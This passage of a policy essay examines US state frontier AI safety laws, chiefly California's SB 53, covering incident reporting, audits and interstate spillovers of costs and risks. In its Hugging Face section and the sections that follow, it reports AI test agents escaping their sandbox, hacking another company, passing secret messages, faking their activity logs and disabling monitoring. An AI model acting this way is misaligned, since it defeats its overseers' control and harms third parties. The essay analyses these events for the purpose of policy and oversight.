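If a state did put a shutdown requirement into force, a Massachusetts legislator who waited to see whether it prevented a catastrophe could not find out by comparing that state with her own. The catastrophes these laws aim to prevent are too rare, and the same models would be running in both states.

### Counting catastrophes

Take a rule that halves the risk, which would be a triumph for any safety law. Say that a state without the rule has a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year and a state with it has a 0.5 percent chance. Nobody knows the true figures, and these serve only to show the arithmetic. A researcher would normally accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and would want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. If one state observed for one year counts as a state-year, each group needs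 roughly this many:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two yearly risks, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. With risks of 0.01 and 0.005, *n* is about 4,700. If 25 states adopted the rule and 25 did not, the study would take nearly 190 years. Over that time, the researcher would expect about 47 catastrophes in the states without the rule and 23 or 24 in the others. If the risks were ten times as high, at 10 percent and 5 percent, the study would still take about 17 years.

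These figures understate how long a study would take, because the formula treats every state-year as a separate trial. As Frazier (2025) points out in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, developers do not train a different version of a leading model for each state. A dangerous flaw in a model is therefore present in every state at the same time. If outcomes within each group of 25 states had a correlation of 0.1 in any one year, the study would need 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as much data, and the 190 years would become about 640. If all the states' outcomes moved together, 50 states would supply one observation a year, and the two groups would not differ however long the study ran. A researcher could only compare the whole country before and after the rule. That would take about 4,700 years of data from each period, and developers replace their models every few months.

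A year without a catastrophe is also very weak evidence, because it has a 99 percent chance of happening at the higher risk and a 99.5 percent chance at the lower one. Someone who began the year thinking the two risks equally likely should end it 50.1 percent confident in the lower one, and only about 51 percent confident after ten such years. Such years therefore give little support to a governor who says the law is working or to a lobbyist who says it was unnecessary. A single catastrophe would be stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely at the higher risk, but the law is meant to prevent one.

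### What officials can observe instead

State laws can still produce evidence about other things, and some of it bears on the risk.

| What officials can observe | Source of the evidence | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether developers publish frameworks and follow them | The documents themselves; from 2028, audits in Illinois | Indirect, because a developer can keep weak promises perfectly |
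| Which incidents reach regulators | Reports to California since January 2026; yearly summaries from 2027 | The closest of the four, if the incidents resemble the early stages of a catastrophe |
| Whether audits find anything | Illinois, from 2028 | Partial, because a clean audit can mean safe conduct, easy promises or a lenient auditor |
| What compliance costs | Companies' accounts and estimates | None, though legislators need it to judge whether any gain in safety is worth the price |

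Incidents come closest to being evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model that escapes its developer's control has already taken one of the three routes to catastrophe that the laws list, even if it does little damage. Nobody knows what share of such escapes would end in mass casualties, so a count of them cannot give the probability of a disaster, but it may show whether developers' control is getting better or worse.

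*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from experts after vetoing SB 1047, gave producing this kind of evidence as one reason to legislate. According to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the report favoured policies that generate new evidence through transparency, adversarial testing, outside audits and the reporting of adverse events. It also found that developers disclosed too little about how they reduced risks and tested their models internally.

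*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench an ineffective approach, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law such as SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Later laws can then rest on better information.

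This argument is sensible, and it holds even though the statistical comparison fails, because a legislature can learn that a safeguard has broken down without knowing how many catastrophes it would have prevented. It also appeals to people who dislike heavier regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Some of the people making the argument are insiders, though. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

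The argument depends on verification, but SB 53 relies much more on trust. An earlier version of the bill required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not. That leaves published documents, a duty to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and an attorney general who can sue.

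### A dispute over a framework

The first of these ran into trouble within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the group had misread the framework. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in its safety report on the model.

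The dispute was over what OpenAI's own document required. SB 53 leaves room for such disputes because, according to another California State Assembly analysis, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and breaking one can cost up to $1 million. If regulators counted violations, the developers with the vaguest frameworks might have the best records. A developer may also revise its framework at any time if it publishes and justifies the revision, so the standard can change while someone is measuring compliance with it.

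State officials told Fortune they could not confirm or deny an investigation. That is normal for law enforcement, but it means other states cannot learn whether California accepted OpenAI's reading, was still investigating or had never looked into it.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested SB 53's reporting rule much better. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED explained that their instructions called for hacking but not for leaving the test or attacking another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21.

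California's legislators wrote SB 53 with loss of control in mind. But after a large developer based in San Francisco lost control of its models, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his testimony and a later statement from the office that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

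Snow was plainly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, is harder to rule out. An independent report by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), exempts a test only if it is "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer.

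So OpenAI arguably did have to report, although the deception must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether it did. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified. The rule failed a practical test in either case. Either the definition missed an event that legislators evidently wanted to hear about, or the incident met the definition and neither the developer nor the state office recognised it.

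People know about this flaw only because Hugging Face caught the intruders and OpenAI chose to disclose what had happened, not because the state's reporting system revealed it. An incident that falls below the threshold and stays secret does not appear in the state's data, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether there were few incidents to report or the rule missed many. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

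The yearly summaries will help only a little, and the first is not due until 2027. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), describes a portal for incident reports and for developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but gives no figures for either. The yearly summaries will go to the Legislature and the governor, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The list does not mention the governments of other states, which are the main audience in the laboratory argument.

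### How California responded

California moved quickly once the gap was public. OpenAI asked the state to toughen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Some of what he asked for, such as a way to shut models down in an emergency, had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

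The recommendations came out on November 18. They would shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents that developers report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. None of this is law yet, and the Legislature does not return until December 7.

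Part of this is learning from a result. A rule in force failed to cover an incident, and officials proposed to change it. That is more than any state learned from Colorado's AI Act. But the incident supports some of the recommendations much more strongly than others. It is good evidence that the reporting threshold was too high. It provides little evidence on whether 48 hours is a better deadline than 15 days, because officials considered the incident unreportable, so no deadline applied. It also does not show that a state shutdown order would have helped, because Hugging Face had ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

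Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident. He may be right, although he was also running for Congress partly on his record on AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode went further, arguing that SB 1047's mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent such incidents. SB 1047 never took effect, and California's experience with a weaker law cannot confirm his claim.

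New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws will take effect in January 2027 with the same gap unless their legislatures, or New York's regulators, close it first. Their response would be a fair test of whether states learn from one another, because there is now a result about text that all three states share, and the other two did not have to produce it themselves.

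### The case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

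The suit alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, in part by misleading people about the safety of its testing. It also alleges that unsafe development and testing amounted to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. Both claims rest on general laws that long predate frontier AI. Neither is brought directly under SB 53, although a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

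The remedies also differ. Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but he also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

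The most useful information about risk to come out of the case so far may be OpenAI's count of how often agents slipped out of its control in tests. The complaint says the company reported more than 80 such occasions to Bonta's office. As IBTimes UK notes, the figure is self-reported, and it does not mean that anyone has confirmed 80 attacks. Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

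Unlike catastrophes, incidents on this scale are common enough to count. If a developer had 80 in one year and 40 in the next, chance alone would produce a change that large less than once in a thousand times, provided that the incidents were independent. A state could therefore find out in two years whether losses of control were becoming less frequent, while the same study of catastrophes would take centuries. It would take more work to show that the state's law was the reason for a decline.

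But the count would be easy to misread. A company that watches its agents more closely will find more incidents, so a law that improved monitoring might at first raise the count. A company that runs ten times as many tests will have more incidents even if each test is safer. The count could also fall because agents had become better at hiding what they do. The complaint says that OpenAI discovered in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that the company later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A useful count would need a fixed definition of an incident, a record of how much testing each company did, and some independent check on what its monitors missed.

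### What outside investigators could see

Audits should provide an independent check, but Illinois's do not begin until 2028. The closest thing to audit evidence so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They found much that the public would not otherwise have known, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

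METR and Redwood were able to investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and they did so on its terms. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. An Illinois auditor will have to report on a developer's internal controls, a subject close to what METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. If the first Illinois audits find more than voluntary investigations have, that will be some evidence that compulsory access matters.

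Access is only part of the problem, because companies can choose which auditors to hire. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the November recommendations include licensing auditors and, possibly, having state officials assign evaluations to them. If officials assigned auditors at random, researchers could also see whether some auditors consistently found more problems than others at the same companies. This would be a proper experiment within one state, with no need for an untreated state as a comparison.

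### Whether SB 53 was built to teach anything

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, doubts that laws like these should be called experiments. An experiment, he writes, has a clear problem statement, a testable hypothesis, an intervention, data collection, an analysis of the results and ideally some replication. Most laws have only the intervention. They also tend to stay on the books whatever happens, unless legislators give them an expiry date. Frazier proposes that states set clear objectives, measurable outcomes and an expiry date for each law, and collect data openly. NIST, the federal standards agency, would keep a national record of the results.

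He was writing in September 2025, days before Newsom signed SB 53, and called the bill an outlier because it requires regular review of its definitions. The text of the law only partly supports that praise.

SB 53 has a problem statement and something close to a hypothesis. The California Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, that mandatory reporting was necessary to give the government "timely and accurate information", and that incident reports would let the government monitor and respond to emerging threats. These claims are testable because they concern information rather than how many catastrophes the law would prevent. An event in the summer of 2026 tested them, and the Legislature's prediction did badly. The government got its information from voluntary disclosure by the company involved and from investigators whom the company had chosen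 to admit.

Besides the incident summaries, the law requires the attorney general to produce a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblower reports, starting in 2027. But it sets no pre-2026 baseline and no measure of success, and it does not require anyone to find out how many incidents go unreported.

The yearly review that Frazier praised, conducted by the Department of Technology, covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine who is subject to the law. The review clause does not mention the reporting deadline or the definitions of critical safety incident and catastrophic risk. The flaw that the Hugging Face incident exposed therefore falls outside the only regular review the law requires, and Newsom had to issue a separate order to get recommendations on it.

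Frazier is right that SB 53 has no end date, but it is less clear that it needs one. A sunset clause is useful when legislators would not otherwise review a law. California was already reconsidering SB 53 within nine months of its taking effect, prompted by a public failure. An early expiry date could also have ended the law before it produced its first incident summary. The law could instead require an evaluation, with a public report on whether it is doing what legislators claimed in its findings. This would serve Frazier's purpose with less risk of losing the data.

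Some of the measurement would not be hard. A state could compare the incidents that developers report with those that come to light through lawsuits, journalists, victims or auditors. Suppose developers reported 30 incidents, other sources found 20, and 15 were on both lists. Developers would then have reported three-quarters of the incidents that the other sources found. If that share held generally, the true total would be about 40. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method works well only if the two lists are independent. These would not be entirely independent, because an incident that does obvious damage is more likely to appear on both, so the estimate would tend to be too low. It would still give California a figure for how much its reporting rule misses, which the state does not have now.

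Singer and colleagues also describe SB 53 as an experiment that could give federal policymakers real-world evidence. They list choices California still has to make as it carries out the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. These choices affect what anyone can learn from the law. Frameworks can be compared if they follow a common structure, and incident counts are meaningful only if officials classify similar events the same way from year to year. Reports will probably jump if California widens the definition of a reportable incident, as the November recommendations propose. Unless officials keep a separate count under the old definition, nobody will know how much of the increase came from the models rather than the new definition.

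## Who outside the state bears the risks and the costs

California's taxpayers pay for the office that receives SB 53's incident reports, but people in every state would benefit if those reports make models safer. People in other states can also bear a rule's costs. If a strict law slows down a San Francisco developer, some of the customers and shareholders who lose money live in Ohio. Brandeis assumed that a state trying out a policy would bear the consequences. When outsiders bear them instead, a state may reject a rule the country needs or pass one that does the country more harm than good.

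### The assignment principle

*Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates 2002) recommends giving each public service to the lowest level of government whose territory includes its benefits and costs. Under this principle, a city should run its parks, which mostly serve the city, and the national government should pay for the army, which protects everyone in the country. Oates wrote mainly about taxes and spending but included regulatory powers, and he offered the principle as a guideline rather than a firm rule.

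He had two reasons for starting at the lowest level of government. Local officials know more about what their residents want, and national politicians are under pressure to treat every place alike even where needs differ. Neither reason applies strongly to catastrophic AI risk. Illinois legislators probably know nothing about their state that would justify a different rule on AI-assisted bioweapons from the one Ohio needs.

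*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) explains that a local government usually provides too little of anything outsiders also enjoy if it counts only its own residents' benefits. The paper describes a model by the economists Besley and Coate in which two communities want different amounts of a public good. Local control works better when spillovers are weak, because each community gets what suits it, but central control works better when they are strong. A frontier model that could help someone start an epidemic has very strong spillovers, since the disease would spread across borders.

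Other uses of AI are much more local. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) include mortgage screening and self-driving cars among the subjects suited to state regulation. They see foundation model development as a national industry, because developers spend heavily up front and then sell much the same product everywhere at a low cost per customer. A state regulating such an industry cannot easily work out or take into account what its rule costs the rest of the country. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this weakens the case for state authority but does not eliminate it.

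### Two invented rules

Suppose a safety rule would cost developers $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of expected harm across the country. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $3 trillion catastrophe counts as $3 billion. The country's expected net gain would be $2 billion.

Most developers are in one state, which has 12 percent of the population and receives 80 percent of developers' gains through profits, wages and taxes. If the harm would fall evenly on the population, the rule saves this state $0.36 billion and costs it $0.8 billion. Legislators who consider only the effects on their own residents reject the rule.

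If a rule cost developers $4 billion and avoided the same $3 billion of harm, the country would lose $1 billion. A small state with 6 percent of the population and 2 percent of developers' gains would still adopt it, because the state would bear $0.08 billion of the cost and avoid $0.18 billion of harm. Everyone else would bear $3.92 billion of the cost and avoid $2.82 billion of harm.

Both mistakes come from the same mismatch. Let *B* be the national harm that a rule avoids and *C* its national cost. Let *s* be the state's share of the harm and *g* its share of developers' gains. The state comes out ahead when *sB* is greater than *gC*, or

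*B*/*C* > *g*/*s*

A rule benefits the country as a whole whenever *B*/*C* is greater than 1. The home state, with 80 percent of the gains and 12 percent of the harm, will accept a rule only if its benefits are at least 6.7 times its cost. The small state will accept any rule whose benefits exceed a third of its cost. A state's choice reliably matches the country's only if its share of the gains equals its share of the harm.

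The population shares are roughly those of California and New York, but every other number is invented, and some of the simplifications affect the result. The example assumes that developers absorb the whole cost. If they passed two-thirds of it on to customers spread evenly over the population, the home state's share of the cost of the $1 billion rule would fall to about $0.35 billion, and it would accept the rule. The small state's share of the cost of the $4 billion rule would rise to about $0.19 billion, and it would reject the rule. Both states would then make the same choices as the country as a whole. If developers passed on only half, neither state would change its original decision.

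The example assumes that the small state's law changes what developers do everywhere. If developers could comply by changing their product only in that state, outsiders would bear little of the cost and get little of the protection. The example also leaves out harm abroad. Congress doesn't represent people in France or India, so a national government, like a state government, can undercount the harm its companies might do to outsiders.

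In theory, states could solve this problem by bargaining. The rest of the country gains $2.44 billion from the $1 billion rule, while the home state loses $0.44 billion, so if the rest of the country paid the home state half a billion dollars, both would be better off. Agrawal and colleagues describe models in which communities solve the problem by making such transfers voluntarily, but they regard these models as exceptions. The usual remedy is a matching grant, in which the central government pays part of the local cost. For AI rules, Congress would have to compensate California for regulating its own industry, which seems unlikely.

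Above all, the example leaves out politics. No legislator has a reliable figure for the harm a rule would prevent, and governors may care about their donors, their next election or people in other states.

### The veto of SB 1047

The closest real case to the home state's refusal is Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, after California's legislature had passed it. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

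Governor Newsom's veto message (California Governor's Office, 2024) notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objections concerned the bill's design. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large system even when people used it for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), released the same day, named three experts who would help supply that evidence.

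Newsom had spoken more openly about the industry beforehand. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, on September 17 he raised the bill's possible "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, and its effect on the competitiveness of California's AI industry. "I want to maintain our dominance," he told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He added that he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

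Some of the bill's supporters thought the official reasons were a cover. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. He suggested that Newsom was really worried about the industry, had given in to lobbying, or was thinking of his presidential ambitions. The point about small models is a good one, but it doesn't show which motive was at work. Of these motives, only worry about the industry closely matches the example, in which officials weigh gains and losses to their own residents.

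The legislature's vote to pass the bill is harder to reconcile with the prediction, because legislators represent the same Californians and spend the same tax revenue as the governor. A governor who thought the bill was badly drafted would also have vetoed it.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, fits better. A state with many developers should still accept a rule that costs very little. Suppose a rule cost developers $50 million and prevented $400 million of harm. If the home state bore $40 million of the cost and avoided $48 million of the harm, it would agree to the rule. SB 53 looks like a rule of this kind, since it mainly requires large developers to publish documents that they were mostly publishing already. But Newsom had promised to return to the subject once he had expert advice, and he did, so a veto followed by a narrower law is also what we would expect if he meant what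 he said.

### What California has to lose

California's stake in AI is clearest in its income tax. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, which are worth more when AI stocks rise, and the state taxes that pay. In December 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* estimated withholding on this stock pay at more than $10 billion a year and attributed a quarter of the recent growth in withholding to it. CalMatters (2026) reported that stock pay at some of the biggest technology companies supplied about 10 percent of all the income tax that employers withheld in 2025.

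The sums have since grown. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion* (2025) reported that the state still expected a deficit of about $18 billion for the next fiscal year. By May 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office was forecasting $25 billion more from the main taxes over a multi-year budget window than the governor's January budget had, according to CalTax's *Revenue Now $25 Billion Ahead of January Budget Proposal’s Projections* (2026). The office warned that these revenues "appear unsustainable". It also found that the state was spending beyond its means despite the boom, as Webster reported in *California’s AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits*. California therefore has good reason to worry about anything that might end the boom.

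Investment is also concentrated. California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper wrote that this money helped turn the state's deficit into a projected surplus.

These figures overstate what a frontier AI law puts at risk. The Legislative Analyst's Office names Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom among the companies, so much of the tax depends on the wider boom rather than on the developers that SB 53 regulates. Many of those developers' shareholders also live outside California, so the example's 80 percent looks high.

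The timing is a bigger problem for the prediction. California's stake grew between 2024 and 2026, which should have made the state gentler with developers. Instead, its attorney general sued OpenAI, and state agencies recommended powers to shut models down. The Hugging Face incident may have raised officials' estimate of the harm, which would explain the tougher approach. But if the estimate can be changed to fit whatever the state does, the example cannot be used to predict what the state will do next. It is more useful for showing how a state's interests can differ from the country's.

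### States with few developers

If California has 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, the other 18 are spread among all other states and countries. New York and Illinois therefore have less to lose from a strict rule, and their laws do go further than California's on reporting deadlines and fines. Illinois's law also goes further on audits.

These differences are small, however, and New York gave up a stricter bill to come closer to California. Most states have few developers and a full share of the risk, so if the example held generally, dozens of them would have passed frontier AI laws by now, but 47 states have not. Party loyalty and White House opposition explain some of this. Another likely reason is that once three states regulate companies that sell nationwide, a fourth state gains little protection from passing its own law, so it can free-ride on the other states' protection as well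 as on their information.

Nobody has shown that the New York or Illinois law costs the country more than it saves. Vermont's 2014 law on labelling genetically modified food is a more likely example of a small state making that mistake. Food producers sold to the whole country, and experts broadly agreed that the food posed no added risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress replaced the rule with a much weaker federal one less than a month after Vermont's took effect. Industry also worried that other states would follow, since about half had similar proposals pending.

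Scholars have studied overly strict regulation less than overly lax regulation, but the legal scholar Swire describes "not in my backyard" politics as a "Race to the Bottom in Reverse". A community blocks a facility that the wider public needs, because the benefits would go elsewhere.

### Whether competition lowers standards

The example holds each state's share of the industry fixed. If companies can move, there may be a race to the bottom, in which one state relaxes its rules to attract them, its neighbours do the same, and all of them end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted.

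Economic theory does not settle whether such races happen. Oates notes that in some models competition leads governments to choose efficient standards, just as it leads firms to set efficient prices, while in others it makes standards too lax. He put more weight on what happened when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s. The studies he reviewed found no decline in pollution control spending or environmental quality, and there was some evidence of a race to the top.

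Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested the theory more directly. He examined how vigorously each state enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste every year from 1985 to 2000, and whether it reacted to the states it competed with for investment. In a race to the bottom, a state should ease off when its competitors are laxer but not tighten up when they are stricter. States did react to their competitors, but not in this one-sided way. In his doctoral thesis, Konisky had found that competition led some states to weaken their efforts and others to strengthen them.

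When Konisky and Woods studied a longer period in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, covering 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution, they did find the lopsided pattern. For mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, also found that economic competition between states helped to spread laws barring state agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. The 2007 result is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the race to the bottom, at least in environmental enforcement.

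Regulatory races appear to be unusual across a wider range of subjects. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance. They argue that a race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules with the aim of influencing those moves. They found that both conditions hold only rarely, and that when rules converge, the reason is more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation. The three frontier AI laws also came to resemble one another in this way.

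Frontier AI differs from pollution in ways that could make a race to weaken regulation more likely. The environmental studies mostly concern states enforcing federal standards, but no federal statute on frontier AI safety exists, so a state can choose to have no rule. People who live near a polluting mine also have an obvious reason to resist lax enforcement, whereas a state that attracted a careless AI developer would get the jobs and bear only a small share of the risk.

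But state AI laws can reach developers located in other states. A mining company that leaves a strict state for a lax one operates under the lax state's rules, while an AI developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin but keeps its California customers may still be subject to California's. SB 1047 would have applied to any company that did business in California and met its thresholds, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. New York's act covers models that developers deploy in the state as well as those they build there. To escape rules like these, a developer has to give up customers as well as move. That removes much of the reason to move, and with it the first of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions.

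### Threats to leave and actual moves

A threat to leave a state can influence its governor even if nobody leaves. In 2024 a coalition asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association. The coalition warned that the bill was "threatening California’s footing as the home of the world’s leading AI companies" and predicted that it would bring high compliance costs and significant liability risks and give other countries an opening to dominate AI.

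After the veto, nobody could test this warning, just as nobody could test the forecasts about Colorado's AI Act. Evidence of relocation would have to show that a developer had moved something substantial and that it did so because of the law rather than taxes, rents or electricity prices. The effect on California would also depend on what moved. If a company trains its next model in another state's data centre while its researchers stay in San Francisco, California keeps most of the income tax. If the researchers leave, California loses the tax on their pay, even though its safety law may still apply to their employer. A threat to move staff can therefore alarm a state's budget officials even when moving them would not exempt the company from the law.

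California has so far kept much of the industry. The $366 billion of venture capital arrived in the year that SB 53 took effect, and half of it was linked to two companies that the law was written to cover. This is strong evidence against the idea that any state safety law would drive investment away. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, which was more demanding. A smaller company may also have left, and investment might have been higher without SB 53.

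### When Congress does not act

The assignment principle compares a state government with a national government that is willing to act. When Congress has passed nothing, the alternative to a state's rule is no rule. In the invented example, the small state would adopt the $1 billion rule that the home state rejected, because it would bear $0.02 billion of the cost and save $0.18 billion. If developers then followed the rule everywhere, the country would gain $2 billion that neither Congress nor the home state had been willing to provide.

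Newsom accepted a version of this argument even as he vetoed SB 1047. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. Fu and Phillips-Robins also expect states to step in when national politics is gridlocked. A state may hope to force Congress to respond, to show that an approach is workable, or to gain leverage in negotiations over a later federal law.

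But the same argument would let the small state impose the $4 billion rule. The people who pay for that mistake cannot vote in the state that made it. Their only remedy is to turn to Congress, whose inaction justified the state's rule. That remedy may also work better against strict rules than against lax ones. Food companies knew what Vermont's labels would cost them and could lobby against the law immediately. The future victims of an AI catastrophe do not know that they will be victims, so no comparable group will press Congress to act when a state has been too lenient.

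We can still learn something from which states adopt a rule. If California's officials count only their own residents and estimate correctly, any rule they accept should benefit the country by far more than it costs, because so much of the cost falls on Californians. Illinois could accept a rule whose national benefits don't far exceed its costs. California's enactment of SB 53's core duties is therefore stronger evidence for adopting those duties nationally than Illinois's audit requirement is for adopting audits nationally, even though audits may turn out to be more useful. This inference is weakest when a rule costs so little that politicians would pass it for the credit alone, which may be true of SB 53.

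## Whether one large state sets the rule for the country

Illinois's audits can protect people in Ohio, or cost them money, only if the audited companies behave the same way in both states. Companies can often choose to follow a state's rule for customers in that state and change nothing elsewhere, and a state can serve as a laboratory only if they do so.

### Two forms of the California effect

When companies follow one state's rule everywhere, scholars call it the California effect (Vogel 1995, *Trading up*). California has a large market and tends to prefer strict consumer and environmental rules. A manufacturer that wants to sell there has to meet them, and if one production line is cheaper than two, it will build everything to California's standard. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) uses the same reasoning to explain why European Union rules shape products around the world.

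Bradford separates two forms of the effect. In the de facto form, companies apply the strict rule everywhere while the law elsewhere stays the same. In the de jure form, other governments adopt the rule. She expects companies to adapt first and then press their own governments for the same rule, so that domestic rivals have to meet it too. But New York agreed to copy SB 53 before any company had to obey it. There is also statistical evidence for the de jure form. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves, although this association does not prove that trade is the cause.

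Critics of state AI laws worry about the de facto form, in which a company follows California's law in Ohio, because Ohioans have had no vote on that law. When New York copies a California law, New Yorkers who dislike it can vote out the legislators who copied it.

### Bradford's conditions and frontier AI

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set the rule for others if it has a large market, the capacity to regulate, and a preference for strict rules. The targets of its regulation must also be unable to leave, and companies must be unable to vary the regulated conduct by territory.

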